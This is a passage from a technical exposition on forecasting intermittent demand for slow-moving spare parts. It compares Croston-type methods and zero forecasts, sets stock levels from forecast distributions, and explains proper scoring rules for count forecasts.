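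The result, 0.204, estimates the rate. It does not predict when the next sale will come or how large it will be.

Croston's forecast is slightly too high on average. *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020) traces this to the division, because the average of 1/interval is not the same as 1/(average interval). If intervals of 1 and 9 weeks are equally common, the average interval is 5 weeks and the true frequency is 0.2 sales a week, but the average of 1/1 and 1/9 is 0.56. A smoothed interval varies much less than single intervals do, so the actual bias is far smaller. If a sale has the same chance p in every period, the forecast is too high by a proportion of roughly

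α/(2 − α) × (1 − p)

For the pump seal this is about 4%.

The Syntetos-Boylan correction multiplies Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2, which lowers 0.204 to 0.194. This cancels the bias almost exactly when sales are rare, and the review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the corrected estimates as approximately unbiased. But Croston's forecast has no bias if a product sells in every period, so with α = 0.1 the correction makes it 5% too low. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) therefore calls the correction incorrect for demand that is not intermittent.

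A bigger weakness is that Croston's method does not update its forecast in weeks without a sale. If every customer scrapped the machine that uses the seal, the forecast would stay at 0.204 forever. The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai variant therefore replaces the interval with the probability of a sale, which it updates every week, and multiplies this by the smoothed size. The probability is 0.2 after week 3 and falls to 0.2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.086 after eight weeks without a sale. The sale in week 12 raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.086 = 0.177, so the new forecast is 0.177 × 1.1 = 0.195.

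| Method | After week 3 | After week 11 | After week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.277 |
| Croston | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| Teunter-Syntetos-Babai | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.195 |

The true rate was 0.2 throughout, so the drop to 0.086 was a mistake. A method that lowers its estimate when a part has stopped selling will also sometimes lower it during an ordinary quiet spell.

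All these methods give only a point forecast. Croston discussed possible models of demand, but according to *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, those models allow negative and fractional values, so they don't provide a forecast distribution for counts.

### Zero against the real methods

Absolute error puts methods that forecast the mean at a disadvantage, however well they work. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, tested a moving average, exponential smoothing and three Croston-type methods on 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts, with a forecast of zero as a benchmark. The zero forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.58, and no other method got below 2.90. They had expected it to come last, since it is useless for deciding what to stock.

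More surprisingly, the zero forecast also had the lowest root mean squared error, at 5.86 compared with at least 6.00 for the others. Teunter and Duncan attribute this to a weaker form of the same effect, but their own example contradicts that explanation, because the correct forecast has the lower squared error. If demand is 0 in nine months out of ten and 10 units in the other, a forecast of 0 has a mean absolute error of 1, and the correct mean of 1 has a mean absolute error of 1.8. Their mean squared errors are 10 and 9, respectively.

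A likelier explanation is that the methods had too little data to estimate the mean. For a Poisson count with mean μ, forecasting zero adds μ² to the expected squared error, while forecasting the average of the last n periods adds the variance of that average, μ/n. The average is better only if μn, the expected total over those n periods, is greater than 1. The Air Force parts averaged about one order a year, and exponential smoothing with the constant that Teunter and Duncan used is about as precise as a 12-month average. Variation in order size makes the mean even harder to estimate.

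Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay*, found the same pattern in absolute error. In their test on Air Force parts, a forecast of zero had a mean absolute error of 1.17, compared with 2.17 for the Teunter-Syntetos-Babai variant, 2.65 for Syntetos-Boylan and 2.73 for Croston. The scaled squared errors of all four were almost equal, between 1.63 and 1.66. The zero forecast also had the lowest absolute error on two of their four other data sets. On a set of car parts in which only 22% of the observations are zero, its absolute error was 4.14, while the other three methods had errors of 3.66 or less.

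A lower MASE on a mostly-zero series can easily be mistaken for progress. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a neural network from Google that forecasts series it was not trained on. They simulated intermittent series in which a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages five units. TimesFM-3's MASE was more than a fifth lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method. They then added a forecast of zero to the comparison, and it had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every series length they tried.

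TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles and uses the median as its point forecast. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the average of the nine quantiles instead, its ranking changed completely:

| Forecast | Scaled absolute error (MASE) | Scaled squared error (RMSSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
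| Average of past counts | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |

The two TimesFM-3 rows come from the same forecast distributions. The median scores much better on absolute error, but it is so low that a shop stocking to it would keep running out. The neural network and the average of past counts have about the same squared error. That average is hard to beat here because the simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, so past counts could not help predict when demand would occur.

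In the talk *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, Kolassa (2016) recommends squared error for point forecasts and advises those who must report an absolute measure to report the bias too. The bias of a zero forecast equals average demand, so it would be hard to overlook.

### Telling the forecaster which number to give

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that many evaluations go wrong because nobody has told the forecasters what to report. To demonstrate this, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. A statistician who knows how the values arise reports the true mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows what the statistician knows and also which error measure will apply. In the table, relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

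| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician has perfect knowledge but loses narrowly to the pessimist on absolute error and loses to the optimist on relative error. Mr. Bayes wins or ties on every error measure because he reports a different summary of the same distribution for each one. For absolute error, for example, he reports the median, which is 0.455 times the mean.

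Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a point forecast must either announce the error measure in advance, so the forecaster can work out the best number for it, or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean or the 90% quantile. In the second case, they must use a measure for which that summary is the best forecast. Gneiting calls such a measure consistent for the summary. An evaluation that uses several measures may need several forecasts. For example, the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both squared and percentage error, and Gneiting points out that no single set of estimates can minimize both.

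Squared error is not the only measure that suits the mean. Gneiting describes a whole family of them, and one is particularly apt for Poisson counts:

y × log(y/x) − y + x

Here y is the count and x is the forecast. In a week without a sale, the penalty is x. If the forecast is zero and a sale occurs, the penalty is infinite, so nobody could win by always forecasting zero.

Some summaries have no consistent error measure. Gneiting proves this for the average of the worst outcomes, which is often used to quantify financial risk. A storekeeper who asked for the average demand in the busiest 1% of weeks would therefore have no error measure that reliably scores the right answer best.

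### Two parts with the same mean and median

Even a forecaster with clear instructions can give the same number for two very different parts. Kolassa's example compares a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.4 to a negative binomial with the same mean and r = 0.2. The probability of a zero is exp(−0.4) = 0.670 for the Poisson and (0.2/0.6)^0.2 = 0.803 for the negative binomial. Both are above one half, so both medians are 0.

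The probability of a count y is the probability of y − 1 multiplied by 0.4/y for the Poisson and by (2/3) × (y − 0.8)/y for the negative binomial. The probabilities of one, two and three are therefore 0.268, 0.054 and 0.007 for the Poisson, and 0.107, 0.043 and 0.021 for the negative binomial. The remaining probability in each case is that of a count above three.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
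|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Chance of zero | 67% | 80% |
| Chance of more than 3 | 0.00078 | 0.026 |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 2 |
| 99% quantile | 2 | 5 |

If these are weekly sales of two spare parts, the first will sell more than three units in a week about once in 25 years and the second about once in 38 weeks. The second part also has more weeks with no sales, so a storekeeper who looked only at how often each part sells would probably worry about the wrong one.

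The best forecast for both parts is 0.4 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. Forecasting zero also has the same expected absolute error, 0.4, for both. A quantile doesn't necessarily distinguish them either, since the 90% quantile is 1 for both parts and the 95% quantile is 2. The large orders begin to show only at higher quantiles.

### When one number is enough

A user whose costs are known and fixed needs only one number. Suppose a missing pump seal costs the storekeeper nine times as much as an unsold one. If demand is Poisson with rate 0.2, the 90% quantile is 1, so she should stock one seal, and the rest of the distribution would not change her decision. Damato, Zambon and colleagues note that the costs of forecast errors are usually unequal, so the right forecast is a quantile rather than the mean. But if a missing seal cost 99 times as much, she would need the 99% quantile,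 which is 2, and she could not work that out from the earlier forecast of 1.

The mean is also enough when only expected totals matter, for example in a purchasing budget. If a warehouse holds 1,000 parts that each sell at a Poisson rate of 0.2 a week, expected sales are 200 units a week, even if the parts tend to sell at the same time. Other summaries of the parts generally don't add up to the same summary of the total. The parts' medians add up to 0. Their 95% quantiles add up to 1,000, although the 95% quantile of the total is about 223 if the parts sell independently. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* (2022) concludes that forecasts that have to add up should be means, judged by squared error.

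Finally, the mean can determine the whole distribution. If everyone trusts a Poisson model, the storekeeper can use a forecast of 0.2 to calculate the chance of any number of sales, and she would learn nothing new from a separate density forecast. The same is true of a negative binomial if she already knows r.

That trust needs evidence, and daily retail sales in a test by Kolassa did not fit the Poisson model. For a slow-moving part, collecting the evidence can take years. The negative binomial part above has about a one in four chance of going a full year without a week of more than three sales. In such a year, a storekeeper who assumed a Poisson distribution would see none of the large orders that make the assumption costly.

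## What a forecast distribution can still tell a decision-maker

A density forecast gives a storekeeper the chances of no sale, one sale or a very large order, which she needs to know even if they are the same every week. If those chances change from week to week, the forecast also lets her act differently when the risk is different. The correlation between forecasts and sales reflects only some of that change, and it does not reflect the shape of the distribution. It is undefined for a forecast that never changes, but such a forecast, if correct, can be all she needs to choose a stock level.

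### Setting a stock level from a fixed distribution

Suppose that the storekeeper restocks at the start of each week. Every unit left over at the end of the week costs her h, and every unit that a customer wants but cannot have costs her s. The last section's argument for unequal misses applies here too. If demand is D, raising the stock from Q to Q + 1 changes her expected cost by

h × P(D ≤ Q) − s × P(D > Q) = (s + h) × P(D ≤ Q) − s

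The best stock is the smallest Q for which P(D ≤ Q) is at least s/(s + h), the critical ratio. This is the newsvendor problem, which Pury (2025), in *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem*, traces back to 1888.

Reveliotis proves in *Optimal order sizing for the newsvendor model with discrete demand* that the rule also holds when demand comes only in certain amounts. Suppose 91% of weeks have no demand, 7% have an order for 2 units and 2% have an order for 12. The best stock is 2 at a critical ratio of 95% and 12 at 99%. A stock of 7 is never better than both, because the expected cost changes linearly between 2 and 12.

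The last section compared two parts that both sell an average of 0.4 units a week, one with Poisson demand and the other with negative binomial demand. If each leftover unit costs $1 and each missing unit costs $99, the critical ratio is 99%, and the storekeeper should stock 2 of the first part and 5 of the second.

| Stock | Expected weekly cost, Poisson part | Expected weekly cost, negative binomial part |
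|---|---|---|
| 0 | $39.60 | $39.60 |
| 2 | $2.48 | $12.85 |
| 5 | $4.60 | $6.93 |

If she swapped the two stock levels, each part would cost her about 85% more than it should. She can avoid this mistake using two forecast distributions that never change.

If the planner can restock only every six weeks, she needs the distribution of total demand over those six weeks. If weekly demands are independent, the 99% quantile of the total is 7 for the part with Poisson demand and 12 for the part with negative binomial demand. Adding the six weekly 99% quantiles would give 12 and 30, far more than she needs. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012), in *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, stress the need to plan over several periods. They conclude from a study of 1,046 car parts that planners should use distributions more flexible than the Poisson.

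A fixed distribution also gives the chance that the shelf will be empty by a certain date. Pury's method starts with today's stock and uses the demand distribution to work out, day by day, the chance of each possible stock level. If pump seals sell at a steady Poisson rate of 0.2 a week and two are on the shelf, the chance that both will be gone is 26% after five weeks, 59% after ten and 91% after twenty. A storekeeper who had only the mean would know only that two seals last ten weeks on average.

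Many firms set a service target instead of working out their costs, which can go wrong when most weeks have no demand. If the storekeeper keeps no seals, 82% of weeks still pass without a shortage, so she meets a 70% target without serving any customers. With one seal in stock, 98% of weeks have no shortage and she meets 91% of demand. She can calculate both the share of weeks without a shortage and the share of demand met from the distribution, but she has to decide which one her target refers to.

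*Accuracy Is Not Service* describes this problem in real spare-parts data. When the researchers set stock from the quantiles of a hurdle model, a 70% target gave a stock of zero for 60.8% of the parts. To fully cover demand in 85% of the periods that had any, the hurdle model needed about 1.6 times as much inventory as a simpler method that corrected a neural network's tendency to forecast too low. A full distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a better stock level than a well-corrected forecast of the mean.

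Airlines can use the same reasoning to decide how many premium seats to hold back. In an example by Gudavadze, a flight has 12 premium seats left, and economy passengers would take any of them for $200. Holding back one more seat pays off if the premium fare multiplied by the chance of selling that seat is at least $200. The forecast of premium demand is a negative binomial with a mean of 4. At a premium fare of $1,000, the airline should hold back six seats, two more than it expects to sell. At $300, it should hold back only two.

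The shape of the distribution matters little in this case. A Poisson forecast with the same mean leads to the same decision at three of Gudavadze's five fares, and to holding back one seat too many at the other two, $300 and $400. The extra seat would cost about $10 a flight at the $300 fare and $6 at the $400 fare, while opening the premium cabin to economy passengers earns more than $1,100 at either fare. The flight is invented, and Gudavadze does not compare revenue across forecasting methods.

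### Acting only in risky weeks

Changes in a forecast are valuable when a user can change her decision from week to week. Meteorologists study such decisions with the cost-loss model, and Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it in detail. A user can pay C for protection against an event that would otherwise cost her L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so she should protect herself when p is greater than C/L.

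Suppose a small depot has no room to stock pump seals. It can reserve a courier for the week for $150, and it loses $1,000 if an order arrives in a week without one, so the cost ratio C/L is 15%. As before, the rate is 0.05 in the 80% of weeks that are quiet and 0.30 in the busy ones. The chance of at least one order is then 1 − exp(−0.05) = 4.9% in a quiet week, 1 − exp(−0.30) = 25.9% in a busy week and 9.1% on average.

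A manager with only the 9.1% would never reserve a courier, and her expected cost would be $91 a week. With the maintenance schedule, she would reserve one only in busy weeks:

0.8 × 0.0488 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $150 = $39 + $30 = $69

She saves 24%, even though the correlation ceiling is 0.30. If she knew exactly when orders would come, she would pay about $14 a week, so the schedule gives her 28% of the possible saving.

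Her saving depends on the price of the courier:

| Cost of protection, as a share of the loss | Weekly cost without the schedule | Weekly cost with the schedule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 | $30 | 0% |
| 6% | $60 | $51 | 15% |
| 9.1% | $91 | $57 | 37% |
| 15% | $91 | $69 | 24% |
| 20% | $91 | $79 | 13% |
| 30% | $91 | $91 | 0% |

She should reserve a courier every week if the cost ratio is below 4.9%, and never if it is above 25.9%. In both cases the schedule is worth nothing to her because it doesn't change what she does.

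The schedule can also make no difference to a stocking decision. A storekeeper deciding how many seals to keep should stock none in any week if her critical ratio is 70%, and one in every week if it is 96%. At 90%, the schedule matters, because she should stock one seal in busy weeks and none in quiet ones.

The Brier skill score is the skill in Murphy's formula, calculated for forecast probabilities of an event coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Richardson reports that it also equals the share of the possible savings that a forecast would bring to a large group of users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For calibrated probabilities, this share is again the squared correlation.

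For the depot, this correlation is 0.29 and its square is 0.086. Across all possible cost ratios, depots would together get 8.6% of the savings possible with perfect foresight. The figure is low mainly because the schedule is useless to most of them. A depot with a cost ratio of 9.1% would get 41% of its possible savings.

Richardson gives a similar example for heavy rain, which occurred in 2% of cases. Five-day forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, which would mean a correlation of about 0.24 if the forecasts were calibrated. Yet some users with low cost ratios could get about 60% of the possible savings. Low ratios seem to be common in practice. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio at 3% for drying raisins, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

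Correlation reflects how well the forecaster distinguishes busy weeks from quiet ones. If the schedule misplaces half of the busy weeks, the correlation between the forecast mean and sales falls from 0.30 to 0.11. The chance of an order is then 15.4% in weeks marked as busy and 7.5% in the others. At a cost ratio of 15%, the saving falls from 24% to less than 1%, and at a ratio of 9.1%, it falls from 37% to 14%.

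Yes-or-no forecasts would be useless to the depot. The most likely number of orders is zero even in a busy week, so the forecast would always be no. *decisions decisions*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes a milder version of this problem. For users with very low or very high cost ratios, decisions based on the centre's single best forecast were worse than those based on climatology. Its ensemble, which gives probabilities, was valuable to a much wider range of users.

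### How much information the schedule adds

Information gain measures what the schedule adds, without reference to anyone's costs. Each week's gain is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the forecast gave to the observed count divided by the probability climatology gave it. The average over all weeks is the information gained, in nats. Climatology here means the true long-run frequencies, 90.9% for no sale and 8.2% for one.

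| Week | Seals sold | Forecast probability | Climatology | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 95.1% | 90.9% | +0.05 |
| Quiet | 1 | 4.8% | 8.2% | −0.55 |
| Busy | 0 | 74.1% | 90.9% | −0.20 |
| Busy | 1 | 22.2% | 8.2% | +0.99 |

Averaged over all possible counts, the gain is 0.0146 nats in a quiet week and 0.1235 in a busy one. The overall average is 0.8 × 0.0146 + 0.2 × 0.1235, or about 0.036 nats a week.

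Climatology leaves 0.335 nats of uncertainty about each week's sales, and the schedule removes only about a ninth of it. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes 0.69 nats, about 19 times as much. On a geometric average across weeks, the forecast gives the actual count a probability only 3.7% higher than climatology does.

The forecast for one part gains 1.9 nats a year over climatology on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so climatology will score better in some years. The expected gain and its standard deviation both grow over time, and the gain reaches twice the standard deviation only after about 250 weeks, or nearly five years.

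The wait is much shorter with many parts. If 250 parts like this one sell independently of each other once the forecasts are known, one week provides as much evidence as those five years. A warehouse with 1,000 such parts would gain about 36 nats a week, enough to make the advantage over climatology unmistakable in the pooled data, although each part's forecasts would still have a correlation of only about 0.30 with its sales.

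### The same mean with a different risk

A forecast can also be informative when its mean stays constant. Suppose that in half the weeks only small workshops buy a certain part, and sales are Poisson with a mean of 0.4. In the other weeks only a contractor buys it, less often but in larger amounts, and sales follow a negative binomial distribution with the same mean. The forecaster always knows which kind of week is coming.

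Her forecast of the mean is 0.4 every week, so the correlation ceiling is zero. But the chance of at least one sale is 33% in a workshop week and 20% in a contractor week, and very large sales are far more likely in a contractor week. Her density forecasts gain about 0.031 nats a week over climatology, nearly as much as the gain from using the maintenance schedule to forecast sales of the pump seal.

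This information also saves money. If a missing unit costs $99 and a leftover one $1, the storekeeper should stock 2 units in workshop weeks and 5 in contractor weeks. If she didn't know which kind of week was coming, she should stock 4, at an expected cost of $5.53 a week. Knowing reduces that cost by 15%, to $4.70.

An analyst could find part of this signal by correlating the forecast chance of a sale with whether a sale occurs. That correlation is 0.15, because sales are more frequent in workshop weeks. The correlation between the forecast mean and the count does not reflect this difference, because the larger size of the contractor's orders exactly offsets their lower frequency.

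Strong dependence without correlation can also arise in less contrived ways than this exact cancellation. Onken, Grünewälder and Obermayer, in *Correlation Coefficients Are Insufficient for Analyzing Spike Count Dependencies*, studied counts of electrical spikes from pairs of nerve cells. They constructed pairs of Poisson counts with zero correlation whose joint uncertainty differed by up to 25% from that of independent counts. They also simulated a small network in which two cells shared two sources of input. One source made the cells' counts rise together and the other moved them in opposite directions, so the correlation could be zero even though both sources still affected the counts.

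The uncertainty in weather forecasts changes from day to day. According to NOAA's *ECONOMIC VALUE OF WEATHER FORECASTS*, some users benefit from an ensemble but not from a single forecast, even when the single forecast is converted into a full probability distribution. NOAA attributes this to the ensemble's ability to indicate how reliable each day's forecast is likely to be.

### When the forecast is only climatology

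A sceptic might say that a density forecast with such a low correlation is just climatology under another name. Whether this is true depends on how the outcomes differ from one forecast to another. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes this precise for strictly proper scores, which are scores whose expected value is best only if forecasters report the distribution they believe. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, write the result for scores where lower is better:

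expected score = entropy − resolution + reliability

The entropy is the expected score of a perfectly known climatology. Resolution measures how far the distribution of outcomes in each group is from climatology when periods are grouped by the forecast that came before them. Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty that grows as the forecasts depart from the distributions of the outcomes that follow them.

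The sceptic is right if the outcomes have the same distribution whatever the forecast was, in which case the resolution is zero. A low correlation doesn't prove that the distribution is the same. Under the squared error of the mean, resolution measures only how much the average outcome varies between groups. Divided by the variance of the outcomes, it equals the squared correlation that a calibrated forecast of the mean would reach. Under the logarithmic score, which counts any change in the distribution, the resolution is the information gain calculated above. For the part that workshops and the contractor buy, the resolution is zero under squared error and 0.031 under the logarithmic score.

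The sceptic is right, however, about a pump seal with a steady rate of 0.2. The forecaster knows nothing particular about the coming week, so the best density she can give is climatology, which has zero resolution. The storekeeper still needs that distribution to choose her stock, but she doesn't need a new one every week. Resolution is also zero if the forecasts change at random, for example because someone shuffled the maintenance schedule. Recalibrating those forecasts against the outcomes would turn them back into climatology.

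A forecast can also be no better than climatology in practice. The depot whose courier costs 30% of the loss makes the same decision every week, so the schedule has resolution but doesn't help the depot.

Climatology is hard to estimate from a short record, because past frequencies assign zero probability to any count that has not yet occurred. A fitted distribution can give such counts some probability, so it may forecast better than past frequencies even without any information about the coming week.

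Pury's test on real sales suggests that this advantage can be small. Pury used the daily February sales of 495,353 products on MercadoLibre, a Latin American online marketplace, to forecast the day in March when a given stock of each product would run out. Many of the products sold only sporadically. Pury evaluated the forecasts with the ranked probability score, which equals the error in days when the forecast is a single day. Forecasts based on past frequencies averaged 4.9, and those based on a set of fitted distributions averaged 4.8.

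The winner of MercadoLibre's own contest scored 3.7, which suggests that better forecasts were possible. The comparison is loose, though, because the contestants forecast sales for April and had twice as much sales history, as well as details about each product.

### When a distribution leads to worse decisions

A density forecast can be worse than climatology if it is wrong and users trust it. Suppose the forecaster for the depot doubles both rates, and so forecasts a 45% chance of an order in busy weeks when the true chance is 26%. A manager whose courier costs 30% of the loss would then reserve one in every busy week. The manager's expected cost would be $99 a week, 9% more than if he or she had ignored the forecasts. The correlation between the forecast mean and sales would still be 0.30.

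This kind of error is easy to correct if the record is long enough. Richardson recommends replacing each forecast probability with the frequency at which the event usually occurs after that forecast. If orders arrived in only 26% of the weeks with a 45% forecast, the analyst would tell the manager 26%.

A distribution with the right mean can also be too narrow. In Pury's test of predicting when stock would run out, forecasts that assumed Poisson demand scored 5.3. Giving every day in March the same chance would have an expected score of 5.2. Sales of most products varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, so the forecasts were too confident about the date. Pury had more success with negative binomial distributions for these products.

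Planners often make a different mistake by fitting a normal curve to counts. For the part with negative binomial demand, which has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1.2, the curve puts 36% of the probability below zero. Its 95% and 99% quantiles both round up to 3, while the correct values are 2 and 5. The planner would stock too much at a critical ratio of 95% and too little at 99%. With the costs used earlier, stocking 3 costs $9.11 a week, 31% more than the $6.93 for stocking 5.

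Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, found a similar pattern for counts that depend on the previous period's count. They gave each normal model the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the true count model, so that only the distribution's shape was wrong. The normal model's 95% quantile was usually too high, but its 99% and 99.5% quantiles were more often too low.

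The normal model's median was less accurate too. For average counts between 1 and 5 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, its expected absolute error was 1.5 to 3 times that of the true median. The difference shrank as the average count grew, because a Poisson distribution with a high mean looks much like a normal curve. Homburg and colleagues advise against using normal approximations for counts at all.

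Often, no past observations fall in the far tail of a forecast distribution. The first section listed several distributions for the pump seal, all with a mean of 0.2. The chance of three or more sales in a week is 0.1% under the Poisson and 2.7% under the hurdle model. The 20-week record contains no such week, which would happen 98% of the time under the Poisson and 58% of the time under the hurdle model, so the record is only weak evidence for choosing between them.

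The choice between the hurdle and Poisson models can still determine what a user does. Suppose protection against a week with three or more sales costs 1% of the loss such a week would cause. She should buy it every week if the hurdle model is right and never if the Poisson is right. If she buys it and the Poisson is right, it costs nearly nine times the expected loss it prevents. If she does nothing and the hurdle model is right, her expected loss is 2.7 times the cost of protection. With only 20 weeks of sales, she would do better to work out her decision under both models and look for evidence from similar parts than to trust the several decimal places that software prints for either probability.

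## How forecast distributions for counts are scored and checked

A forecast distribution is hard to compare with what happened because it gives a probability for every possible count, while each week produces only one count. If the forecast gave a 26% chance of a sale, neither a week with a sale nor a week without one proves it wrong. Statisticians therefore use scoring rules to choose between models such as a Poisson and a hurdle model. A scoring rule assigns each forecast a number based on the count that followed, and the analyst averages these numbers over many periods. Lower is better for all the scores below unless stated otherwise.

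### Why a score should reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one she believes. It is strictly proper if reporting any other distribution worsens her expected score.

Some plausible rules fail this test. Suppose a storekeeper pays a forecaster an amount equal to the probability she gave to the count that occurred. If she believes that demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.4 and reports that belief, her expected payment is 0.52. If she instead reports that a zero is certain, it is 0.67. On a mostly-zero series, she can therefore expect to earn more by reporting no chance of a sale.

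Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how badly such a rule can mislead. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each an ensemble of five simulations. The typical error was 1.55 times as large as the spread of the simulations suggested, so the distributions needed widening. They fitted a normal curve to each ensemble and tried different widths. Four proper scores were best at widths between 1.62 and 2.41 times the ensemble's own spread. Two improper scores were best at 0.05 and 0.02 times that spread, which is practically a point forecast.

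The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the observed count. A short proof shows that it is strictly proper. Suppose the forecaster believes that a count k has probability p_k but reports q_k. Her expected score is then worse than if she had been honest by

Σ p_k × (−log q_k) − Σ p_k × (−log p_k) = −Σ p_k × log(q_k/p_k)

where the sums run over all counts that she considers possible. The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1. Therefore

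−Σ p_k × log(q_k/p_k) ≥ −Σ p_k × (q_k/p_k − 1) = 1 − Σ q_k ≥ 0

The last step holds because her reported probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The loss, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only if q_k = p_k for every count, so any dishonest report worsens her score on average. If q is climatology and p is the correct forecast, the divergence is the information gain from the last section.

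A proper score is not always strictly proper. The squared error of the forecast mean is proper, but it gives the same score to all distributions with the same mean.

### Four scores for counts

Here y is the observed count, p_y is the forecast probability of y, and P_k is the forecast probability of a count of k or fewer.

Logarithmic score = −log p_y

Ranked probability score (RPS) = Σ (P_k − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

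Brier score for zero against non-zero = (q − z)²

Quantile score at level α = α × (y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − α) × (x − y) if y < x

In the RPS, 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the count was k or fewer and 0 otherwise. In the Brier score, q is the forecast chance of at least one event, and z is 1 if any event occurred and 0 otherwise. In the quantile score, x is the forecast quantile.

The RPS is a sum of Brier scores. The first term (k = 0) is the Brier score for a count of zero, and the later terms are the Brier scores for "one or fewer", "two or fewer" and so on.

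The RPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. Suppose the forecast puts all its probability on 2 and the count is 5. P_k jumps from 0 to 1 at k = 2, and 1{y ≤ k} does so at k = 5. They differ by 1 at k = 2, 3 and 4, so the score is 3. For non-integer forecasts, the continuous version (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral and also gives the absolute error.

Analysts can therefore compare point and density forecasts on one scale, in units of the count. The table gives expected scores for the two parts from earlier sections, which each sell 0.4 units a week on average.

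| Forecast | Part with Poisson demand | Part with negative binomial demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 0.536 | 0.642 |
| Correct distribution | 0.287 | 0.350 |

Absolute error favors zero over the correct mean, as before, but the correct distribution beats both.

This comparison puts a forecaster at a disadvantage if she did not mean her 0.4 as a certainty. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* turns each point forecast into a Poisson distribution with that mean before scoring it. For the part with negative binomial demand, this conversion would improve the score of the 0.4 forecast from 0.642 to 0.371. According to the paper, the Poisson probably understates the uncertainty, and teams can submit samples from their own distributions instead.

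### Two forecasts scored by hand

The Poisson forecast for these parts gives zero a probability of 0.670, and the negative binomial gives it 0.803. If nothing sells, the logarithmic scores are −log 0.670 = 0.40 and −log 0.803 = 0.22. For a count of 4, the probabilities are 0.000715 and 0.0112, so the scores are 7.24 and 4.50.

The RPS needs the cumulative probabilities. For the Poisson these are 0.670, 0.938, 0.992 and 0.999 for k = 0 to 3, and practically 1 after that. If nothing sells, the score is

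(0.670 − 1)² + (0.938 − 1)² + (0.992 − 1)² + … = 0.11

If four units sell, it is

0.670² + 0.938² + 0.992² + 0.999² = 3.31

| Score | Count | Poisson forecast | Negative binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 7.24 | 4.50 |
| RPS | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| RPS | 4 | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Brier, zero or not | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Brier, zero or not | 4 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
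| 99% quantile | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 99% quantile | 4 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

The negative binomial has a better logarithmic score than the Poisson at both of those counts, but a worse one at counts of 1 and 2. When one unit sells, the negative binomial scores 2.23 and the Poisson 1.32. If demand really is Poisson, about 27% of weeks have exactly one sale, which is enough to give the Poisson the better average score. The next table weights every possible count by its true probability.

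| Score | Poisson demand: Poisson forecast | Poisson demand: negative binomial forecast | Negative binomial demand: Poisson forecast | Negative binomial demand: negative binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| RPS | 0.287 | 0.308 | 0.371 | 0.350 |
| Brier, zero or not | 0.221 | 0.239 | 0.176 | 0.158 |
| 99% quantile | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.129 | 0.069 |

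Each forecast scores best on all four scores when it is the true distribution. The logarithmic scores of the two correct forecasts, 0.82 and 0.77, differ only because one part is more predictable than the other, so it would be a mistake to compare these two forecasts with each other.

### What each score is sensitive to

The logarithmic score has no upper limit. *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2010), an early version of their study of 1,046 car parts, included a forecast that gave zero demand a probability of one. Its logarithmic score was infinitely bad, because a single sale is enough to make the score infinite. The same forecast had the best mean absolute scaled error, both one month ahead and over several months.

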